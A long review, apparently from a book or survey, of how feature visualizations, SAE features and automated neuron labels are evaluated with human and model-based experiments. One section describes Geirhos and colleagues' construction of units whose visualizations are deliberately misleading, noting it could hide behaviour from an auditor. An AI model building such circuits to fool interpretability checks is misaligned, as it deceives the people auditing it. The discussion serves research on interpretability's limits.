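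They recruited 191 people for the main study and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups saw four visualizations per unit, made with Olah and colleagues' method, MACO with the mask or MACO without it. The fourth group saw none. Each person answered 57 trials, covering 19 classes in all three networks. The analysis left out 17 people who had scored significantly below chance, which leaves 174. (This is a questionable choice. Some of them may have misread the instructions, but a visualization that consistently misled people would also produce scores below chance.)

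Fel and colleagues report the differences between groups as log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the last column shows how many times higher the odds were in the better group.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACO without mask, against no visualization | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against no visualization | 0.69 | 2.0 |
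| MACO without mask, against Olah and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with mask, against Olah and colleagues' method | 0.43 | 1.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant. If someone would be right 60% of the time without visualizations, MACO would raise this to about 75% with the mask and 79% without it. The mask didn't help, and the difference between the two versions of MACO was not significant. People found ViT the hardest network to predict.

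The difference between Olah and colleagues' older method and no visualization was not significant either. Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method doesn't help people understand deeper networks, which seems too strong. The figures in the table imply a difference of about 0.26 in favour of the older method, which would raise 60% to about 66%, almost the same improvement that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2021. Both studies probably show that the older method helps a little.

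MACO's advantage is large enough to take seriously, but it was measured on output units, which are the easiest case. If a unit stands for broccoli, a recognizable picture of broccoli reveals the answer, and the word "broccoli" would presumably work just as well. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which recounts the experiment, suggests a parallel study on directions in the network's activations instead of individual neurons. That would be a harder test because such directions don't come with class names.

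### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*, first posted in June 2023. They argue that however good a visualization looks, it may be a poor guide to a unit's activations on natural images. They support this with a trick, a measurement and a proof.

The trick is to build a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a visualization of a donut. It takes one unit that responds to donuts (D) and one that responds to feathers (F). A small classifier, E, gives 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Three more units combine them:

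B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k, say 100, is larger than any activation of D or F. If a photograph of feathers gives F an activation of 8 and E is 1, then B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8. During gradient ascent E is 0, which forces C to 0 and leaves A equal to D. The algorithm therefore draws a donut, although donuts in photographs have no effect on A.

The classifier is easy to train because images that start from noise never look much like photographs, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues used it to give every output unit of Inception V1 the wrong visualization, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the design, they could make the visualization show the Mona Lisa. Another of their methods needs no classifier. It adds units that respond only at extreme activation levels, because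 synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

No one expects a network to develop such a circuit in ordinary training. The trick matters mainly if a company wants to hide something from an auditor who relies on visualizations. But it also shows that a network can process synthetic images and photographs completely separately. Geirhos and colleagues then measured how much an ordinary network does this.

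They made visualizations for ten output units of an unmodified Inception V1 and compared the activations these produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical of photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means they resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of other classes did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

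Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens just because the synthetic images are unusual, using photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In most layers, two photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph of its class. However, the measurement covers only output units and one method on one network, and other combinations might do better.

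The proof concerns how much anyone can infer from knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest. Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the unit's activation is lowest, at 0, when the pixel is black and highest, at 1, when it is white. The activation might stay at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1, or it might reach 1 by the time the brightness is 0.5 and stay there. The visualizations are identical in both cases, but at a brightness of 0.5 the activation is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Any prediction will therefore be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, and always guessing 0.5 would guarantee an error no larger than that.

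Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for neural networks in general. For any unit and any method of predicting activations from visualizations, some possible unit has the same visualization but a worst-case error of at least half the distance between its lowest and highest activation. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. These limits hold even if the activation is known never to fall as pixels get brighter. Guaranteeing good predictions requires knowing something much stronger, such as that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number.

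### Why people still beat chance

The proof establishes that misleading units are possible, not that they are common. It is therefore compatible with the experiments, including one in which people who saw only synthetic reference images were right 82% of the time. People seem to assume that a photograph will activate a unit if it looks like the unit's visualization. This assumption works for most of the units that Borowski and colleagues tested, but it would fail for other units with the same visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues point out that there is no known way to tell in advance which sort of unit one is looking at. One therefore can't assume that the 82%, which was measured on Inception V1, holds for a different network, let alone one that somebody has tampered with.

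The task in the experiment was also easier than the problem in the proof. Participants only had to tell a very high activation from a very low one, whereas the proof covers every possible image, including those with moderate activations.

Visualizations can help people even though the network processes them very differently from photographs, presumably because people compare the images by eye. A synthetic image can contain recognizable fur or feathers even if it produces unusual activations in the early layers. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing may be why photographs did better in the human experiments.

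Geirhos and colleagues also tested a prediction of their theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception V1 with known human scores, they started gradient ascent from top photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units where the first few steps followed a straighter path (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores, so they treat the result as preliminary.

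The proof also applies to top photographs. The five or ten photographs that activate a unit most don't determine its activation on anything else, and people can build networks whose top photographs are misleading. The measurement is the only one of the three arguments that counts specifically against synthetic images.

### Better images, or both kinds together

Defenders of feature visualization can object that the experiments mostly tested an outdated method. The MACO study partly supports them, since newer images helped people more than older ones. A later method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), starts from real images that activate the unit. It optimizes a synthetic image to produce a similar spread of activations in earlier layers, rather than to maximize the unit's activation. It gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, to keep out irrelevant background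 such as the grass behind a bird. In the paper's user study, people found the resulting images more understandable than MACO's.

An image can be easy to understand and still misrepresent what a unit responds to. VITAL is close to the photographic end of Olah and colleagues' spectrum because it builds its images to match real ones. If those real images share a misleading correlation, the synthetic image may show it too, unless the weighting removes it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with MACO. An accurate image of what a unit responds to may sometimes have to look unnatural.

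The MACO study lacked the most useful comparison, a group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO would beat that simple baseline. Olah and colleagues' method did worse than photographs in 2020 and only matched them in 2021.

The other defence is that nobody should use visualizations alone. Olah and colleagues checked theirs against photographs, and Fel and colleagues recommend combining them with other tools. The closest test of this comes from the 2021 experiment, in which one group saw five photographs and four synthetic images. That group did no better than people who saw only one kind of image. The mixture should have helped if the two kinds had given people different useful information.

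However, that group spent only a few seconds on each trial and could not test their ideas. When Olah and colleagues worked out that a unit responded to fur, they formed a guess from varied visualizations and then searched photographs for evidence. Visualizations may well lead researchers to better guesses, but forced-choice experiments don't measure this. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

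## Comparing whole models with human experiments

In most of the feature-visualization experiments, researchers kept the network fixed and changed the images people saw. They can also keep the task fixed and change the network to test whether some models have more interpretable units than others. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that the field has put almost all its effort into building and comparing methods, and little into asking how interpretable models are or whether newer ones are more interpretable. Two large human studies, from 2023 and 2026, have examined these questions. The second begins with an experiment that casts doubt on the first study's ranking of models.

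### Nine models and no winner among the new ones

Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to think that scale might make units easier to interpret. Models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because both rely on the same image properties. Larger models also have more units, so they may rely less on superposition, and each unit might respond to fewer things.

Their nine models differed in size, design and training. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each appeared in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other trained first on 400 million images with captions. Another ResNet-50 was "robust", meaning it was trained to resist tiny changes to an image designed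 to make a network misclassify it.

Participants did the forced-choice task from the visualization experiments. Some saw photographs as reference images and others saw synthetic images. The researchers used only photographs for the two vision transformers because there was no accepted way to make such synthetic images for them. For each unit, the researchers made ten pairs of query images and collected three responses to each pair.

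Each person completed 40 real trials and five catch trials with obvious answers. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who got more than one catch trial wrong, spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, or finished in less than 135 seconds or more than 2,500. They also excluded people who chose the same position on the screen in over 90% of trials. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. The other 43% were rejected, including 10,570 that failed only because the worker had taken part before.

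The researchers released all the responses, good and bad, as a dataset called *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It covers 767 units and gives the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each response, along with the images people saw. The first version, from July 2023, had just over 120,000 responses, slightly fewer than the final one. The researchers hoped others would use the dataset to develop automated measures, since human experiments are expensive. This one cost about $12,000, and testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

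With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time on every model. No other model beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers chose enough units to detect a gap of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so scale could still have a smaller effect.

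Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did on all seven models where both were available. People did better with synthetic images for the robust ResNet-50 than with those for the ordinary one, but not as well as with photographs. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to people's scores with photographs. With synthetic images, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate models.

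Interpretability scores varied far more between units in the same model than between the averages of different models. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a unit is easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or if it is active on few images. Neither property explained the variation. For example, the correlation between a unit's score and the local contrast of its activations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across models. Layer depth mattered only in the two models trained on captioned images, where people did better on later layers.

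### Less extreme images

The 80% figure comes from an easy test. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set by how strongly they activated the unit. They took reference images from the top 180 and query images from the next 20, then did the same at the bottom of the ranking. People therefore saw only photographs from the outermost 0.02% at either end.

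They then repeated the experiment on the two versions of ResNet-50 with query images from less extreme parts of the ranking, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. The reference images stayed the same. People's accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, which only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million photographs exceed. With synthetic reference images, it was already close to 50%. With photographs as references, it kept falling at the lower percentiles. The units people predicted best in the original experiment were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions.

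Someone who says a unit "detects dogs" normally means it tracks dogs in general, not just that its 200 most activating photographs contain dogs. The next layer receives the unit's activation on every image, and on nearly all images that activation is far from extreme. A score of 80% on the easy version shows that people can recognize the unit's most activating images. A unit is interpretable in a much stronger sense if people can also predict its activation on other images, and the units did badly on that test.

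The horse unit from Network Dissection shows how a person can pass one test and fail the other. Its best label was "horse" when only the strongest activations counted, and "brown" when weaker ones counted too. Someone who had studied its top examples would easily pick a horse over a blue sky, but would have to guess between a brown sofa and a blue sky because neither picture contains a horse.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's activations formed separate clusters, one for each kind of thing it responds to, the query images might come from a different cluster than the reference images. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, found a single smooth hump for each, and concluded that the query images were of the same kind as before. But a unit that responds to both horses and brown sofas could also produce a single hump if its activations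 for the two overlap enough. The test is fair either way if the aim is to find out whether people understand the unit's overall behaviour, because that includes its response to sofas.

Even with a very good description of the unit, people would make more mistakes on photographs at the 85th and 15th percentiles, because these differ less in activation than photographs from the two extremes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this and how much from people's limited understanding. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a similar decline with text. People could spot the odd one out among a language-model feature's examples 78% of the time for the strongest activations and less often for weaker ones, though still more often than by chance.

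### How well people do without knowing anything about the unit

The easy version has its own flaw, because people can sometimes answer correctly without being able to say what the most activating images have in common. Colin and colleagues give the example of a unit whose least activating images all show corn. If only one of the two query images shows corn, the answer is obvious.

Their control experiment used uninformative reference images from the middle of the ranking. On ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and on ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both percentages have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

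These baselines differ by more than the two models' original scores do, so the correction can change which model comes first, depending on the method used.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

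Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 ahead. But ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain, while ViT-B/32 had 46.4. The last row adjusts for this difference, which Colin and colleagues don't do, and shows the two models nearly tied.

Dividing by the available room makes sense if people either understand the unit and answer correctly, or fall back on elimination. If they understand it in a share u of trials and the baseline is b, their score is u + (1 − u)b, and solving for u gives the last row. Real participants probably understand some units only partially, which fits neither case. Error in the baselines alone could move either figure by about two points, so these results are not good evidence that either model is more interpretable.

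Nobody has measured baselines for the other seven models in the same way, so GoogLeNet's first place is also in doubt. The broader finding that scale brings no large improvement is less doubtful, because a gain of ten points or more could have been missed only if the baselines were much lower for large models than for small ones.

When researchers say that a unit detects something, they are making a claim about what activates it. A person who has noticed only that pictures of corn push the unit's activation to its lowest values can't check that claim. They do know something true about the unit, though, so one could argue that using this knowledge to answer by elimination isn't really cheating.

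### Asking people where a feature is active

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to rule out. They used SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, which learn from images with class labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

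In both tasks, people saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top examples and a heatmap for each example. The heatmaps came from a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. In the first task, the rest of the trial went like this:

1. The participant saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active.
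2. The researchers made a RISE heatmap of that photograph and blurred it a little, so the score wouldn't depend on a single pixel.
3. They calculated p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one.
4. They calculated m, the same share for the heatmap's average value.
5. They rescaled p so that a click on a spot of average value would score exactly 0.5.

The rescaled score is

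s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active only on a dog's nose. Most of the heatmap is then nearly blank, and the average value is higher than 80% of the pixels (m = 0.8). A click on a pixel with a higher value than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or 0.875. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 60% of the others scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8, or 0.375, because that part of the picture is almost blank. For a feature with activations spread evenly around the average (m = 0.5), the same two clicks would score 0.95 and 0.60.

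Colin and colleagues call the resulting score localizability and 0.5 the chance level, but the expected score from random clicking depends on the feature. A random click lands below the average with probability m. Its expected score is 0.25 when it does and 0.75 when it doesn't, which gives 0.75 − m/2 overall. That is 0.5 for the evenly spread feature and 0.35 for the dog's nose.

People who know nothing about the feature would probably click on the main object rather than at random. That is often the right place, because the researchers chose features that matter most to the model's classification of an image. Showing people uninformative reference images would be an easy way to measure how well this works. Colin and colleagues did this for the forced choice but report no such control for the clicks. The true guessing level could be well above 0.5, and it could again differ from model to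 model.

### Asking people what a feature is

In the second task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement.

Plausibility measures how well the description fits the feature's top examples. The researchers cut a 96-by-96-pixel square around the most active spot in each of the nine images. The score is the average cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, between the description and the squares. Using squares favors specific descriptions. With whole images, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same for one feature (0.312), but with squares the longer description scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19.

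Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. A language model called MPNet converts each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between all pairs of descriptions. This requires several descriptions per feature, so the researchers used about 300 features from each model, drawn evenly across the range of localizability.

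The two scores can separate some kinds of failure. If people disagree and aren't confident, the feature is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions don't fit the images, they have misread the feature. However, plausibility is also judged on top examples, so it can't expose a description that is much too broad. Colin and colleagues acknowledge they had no direct way to test a written description against the features of the models they studied.

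### Many features, few answers for each

To choose between testing many features once and testing fewer repeatedly, Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2 and simulated smaller versions of it. The average for a random 60 neurons typically differed by 0.006 from the result for all 80. With all 80 neurons but only three trials on a single image for each, the typical error was 0.028, so they chose to test as many features as possible.

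The comparison overstates the accuracy of the larger samples, because the average for 60 of the 80 neurons is necessarily close to the average for all 80. The conclusion is still sensible, since repeating trials on one set of neurons, however many times, would not show whether that set is typical of the model. The drawback is that scores for individual features are unreliable. The main study tested between 545 and 1,305 features per model, and the analysis includes only about one to three clicks for each.

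The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100. The last two columns come from a shorter account of the click experiment by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy | Match with human judgments of broad similarity |
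| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

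ViT-B, a supervised model, scores higher than all four foundation models of about the same size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. The data support this, but ViT-B is the only supervised model of that size in the study. The method may also favour ViT-B, because the researchers selected features by how much they help to classify ImageNet photographs, and a supervised model learns to sort images into named classes. Features that match class names should be easier to find and to describe.

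Confidence was a poor guide to interpretability. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). It was more useful in the 2023 study, where people who saw photographs were more often right when they were more confident, on almost every model. Getting feedback after every trial may have helped them learn when to trust themselves. But people who saw synthetic images got the same feedback, and their confidence was little help in predicting whether they were right.

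### How much depends on the heatmaps, CLIP and the SAE

The localizability score uses RISE heatmaps as the ground truth for where a feature is active. To check this, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. Every model's score fell, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. The comparison somewhat disadvantages HSIC because people had learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps. Even so, the direction of the result seems much more secure than its size.

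Another concern is that CLIP scored the descriptions and was also one of the models under test. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare images with text. All six ranked ViT-B above the four foundation models and ranked SigLIP last, even though SigLIP was one of the six. The original results were therefore not simply due to CLIP giving its own features higher scores, though a bias common to all such models remains possible.

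The features also depend on the SAE. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random starting point, 84% of DINOv2's original features had a close match in the new one, but only 50% of CLIP's did. Leaving out features without a match changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead of all the foundation models. So the ranking doesn't seem to come from unstable features, although it covers only one layer of each model and one type of SAE.

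### What goes with a higher score

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. They started with performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, assigning a class to every pixel, and working out which parts of an image belong to the same object. They found no significant correlation between performance on any of these tasks and any of the interpretability scores, and concluded that interpretability is largely independent of capability.

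That claim is too strong for six models. With so few, a correlation must be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlations with localizability, plausibility and agreement were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48 for the classification task, and −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69 for the pixel task. Only the third task gave values near zero. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be less interpretable.

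The correlation is also very sensitive to how it is calculated and to small differences in the models' scores. Colin and colleagues describe −0.48 as a rank correlation, but it is the ordinary correlation of the published scores. The rank correlation is about −0.75, and it would be −0.55 if DINOv3 and CLIP, which are 0.1 points apart on localizability, swapped ranks.

A larger comparison did find a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automated measure and compared 835 models. More accurate models tended to score lower, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Because the measure imitates the forced-choice task, it may have the same problem with baselines.

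The best predictor in the six-model study was locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer metric:

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, L1 is the sum of their values and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap with four pixels, values of 1, 1, 1, 1 give L1 = 4 and L2 = 2, so H is 0. Values of 1, 0, 0, 0 give an H of 1, and 1, 1, 0, 0 gives about 0.59. The metric does not depend on the pixels' positions, so two active pixels at opposite corners count as just as local as two side by side.

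Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because people find a feature that highlights a dog's nose easier to understand than one that highlights half the picture. Part of the relationship could also come from the method, since the same RISE heatmaps determine both locality and localizability, and people studied RISE heatmaps before they answered. An uninformed click may also be more likely to hit a concentrated feature on the main object. Plausibility is less exposed to this problem, and the ranking of models by plausibility changed little when the researchers used whole images instead of squares around the heatmap's peak.

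The 2023 study found no such relationship across individual units. Both findings could be right, because they concern different kinds of unit and different measures of concentration. Also, a property that predicts differences between models' averages need not predict differences between units within a model.

The other predictor was how well a model matched human judgments of similarity. In these tests, people see three images and pick the odd one out, and researchers check how often the model's activations lead to the same choice. Guessing would match 33% of the time. When the images show very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, the test measures broad similarity. On a dataset called THINGS, agreement with people on broad similarity correlated at 0.84 or 0.85 with all three interpretability scores. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant.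 Matching people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

Colin and colleagues report 33 correlations between properties of the models and interpretability scores. Seven were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. But the tests are far from independent, because models that do well on one interpretability score do well on the others. Locality and broad similarity may also be correlated, and six models are too few to separate their effects.

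Testing the effect of a change to one model gives better evidence than comparing six models. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) gave people the click task with features from the ordinary DINOv2 and from a version trained further on human similarity judgments. Median localizability was 71.2 for the ordinary version and 86.8 for the retrained one, slightly higher than ViT-B's score in the larger study. The analysis included 119 people, some of whom saw features from DINOv3, which scored 78.1.

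Surprisingly, the extra training used judgments about fine distinctions, even though how well a model matched such judgments had not predicted interpretability across the six models. Those models may have differed too little to show a link, with scores between 83.5% and 87.8%. The retrained DINOv2 reached 95.5%. Its features also looked more concentrated, so locality could be the real reason that people found them easier to locate. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84% to 77% after the retraining, and Colin and colleagues suggest that the more concentrated features may be the cause.

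## Scoring a label by predicting activations from it

Even the larger of the two human studies tested only a few thousand features, while OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. To label and score all of them, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 for both tasks that people had done in earlier studies. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, a step called simulation scoring.

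### From activations to a label and back

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reran the procedure and described its settings. For each neuron, it works like this:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Find the five excerpts with the highest activations, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
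3. Show GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and ask for a short label.
4. In a separate call, show GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token from 0 to 10.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The model that writes the label is called the explainer, and the one that predicts activations is the simulator. When a language model is about to write a number, it assigns a probability to each possibility. Bills and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected value:

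s = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

If the simulator gives "0" a probability of 80% and "5" a probability of 20%, the predicted activation is 1. This keeps information about the simulator's uncertainty that a single written number would lose. However, many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so some newer pipelines have the simulator write numbers directly. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the simulator returns a list such as 3.5, 0.0, 8.2, 1.0.

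The simulation score is the same Pearson correlation that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, with the simulator's predictions in place of the list c.

Suppose a neuron responds to musical instruments, but its label is "string instruments". The scoring text has six tokens:

| | The | old | violin | and | drum | broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
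| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 2 and 1.33, and the standard deviations are 3.06 and 2.56. Multiplying each pair of deviations from the means and averaging the products gives 6.67, so the score is 6.67/(3.06 × 2.56), or about 0.85.

That score is high, even though the label misses one of the two words that activate the neuron, because the violin has the stronger activation. If the simulator had predicted 4 for the drum and 0 for the violin, the score would have been 0.22. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions of 0.8 for the violin, 0.4 for the drum and 0 for everything else would score a perfect 1.

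### Which text to use for scoring

The score depends heavily on the excerpts in step 4. Bills and colleagues reported scores on random text alone and on a mixture of top examples and random text, known as top-and-random scoring. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives two reasons for the mixture. Neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. If a neuron is polysemantic, no short label will fit all its activations, but researchers may still want to know whether the method can describe the strongest ones.

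The same label can get very different scores on the two kinds of text. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on the word "violin", which makes up one token in 10,000, and at 2 on various unrelated words that together make up one token in 50. Given the label "violin", the simulator predicts 10 for every "violin" and 0 for everything else. The score would be about 0.34 on a very long random text, because most of the variation in the neuron's activations comes from the unrelated words. It would be about 0.95 on a set of five top excerpts with one "violin" each and five random excerpts with none.

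Ten random excerpts would not show which figure is right, because there is about a 94% chance that their 640 tokens contain no violins. The simulator would then predict 0 throughout, and there would be no correlation to calculate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defends top-and-random scoring on the grounds that small random samples tend to underestimate the true correlation when the strongest activations are rare. That is correct, but 0.95 is still a poor estimate of 0.34, because a top-and-random score mainly measures how well a label predicts the strongest activations.

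The random excerpts are meant to penalize labels that are too broad, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They use 20 top excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts penalize a label such as "nouns", which would lead the simulator to predict activations throughout the random text, but they usually miss labels that are only slightly too broad, as in the extra labels test. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" would probably not be penalized. Bills and colleagues had found a similar "don't stop" neuron and noticed that GPT-4's labels were often too broad.

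### Checks on the score

A label can predict activations well and still miss the ones that matter to the network. Bills and colleagues therefore devised a second score, based on replacing the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL processes a text. If the label captures what matters, GPT-2 XL's predictions of the next token should hardly change. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the activations with a constant, the neuron's average. The ablation score is

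1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the average activation)

Both changes are averages, over the tokens in the text, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If using the average changes the output by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the label is no more useful than a constant, and a bad enough label would score below 0.

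Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the paper's gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of their results. Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show what the neuron does for the network. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

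Another worry was that GPT-4 might write labels that only GPT-4 could use, which could score well because of word associations that mean nothing to people. To check this, Bills and colleagues asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. People were also better than GPT-4 at predicting activations from a label, so some of the labels probably deserved higher scores than they got.

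The researchers also paid people to write labels. These scored higher than GPT-4's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyses the data, notes that both sets scored low.

A year and a half later, Choi and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o-mini to write labels for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. For 100 random neurons, its labels averaged 0.61, and those of a human expert, one of the researchers, averaged 0.55. But the model wrote 25 labels per neuron and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of excerpts. The expert could also see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three labels per neuron. Choi and colleagues found that scores improve quickly with the first few extra attempts, so the human labels might have tied or won if the expert had written as many as the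 model.

The simulator in that comparison was another fine-tuned model, trained on machine-written labels paired with real activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught it to exploit regularities in such labels that people wouldn't recognize. When they repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the machine's labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Those same labels had scored 0.61 on the same neurons with the fine-tuned simulator, so scores from different studies can't be compared unless the simulator is the same.

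### What the 2023 study found

By this measure, GPT-4 explained very few of GPT-2 XL's neurons well. The average score was about 0.15. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.3% of the total, that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the share at 0.6%.

Scores fell with depth. The average was 0.147 in layer 10 of 48, and most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in early layers, according to Lee and colleagues. Scores also dropped sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose.

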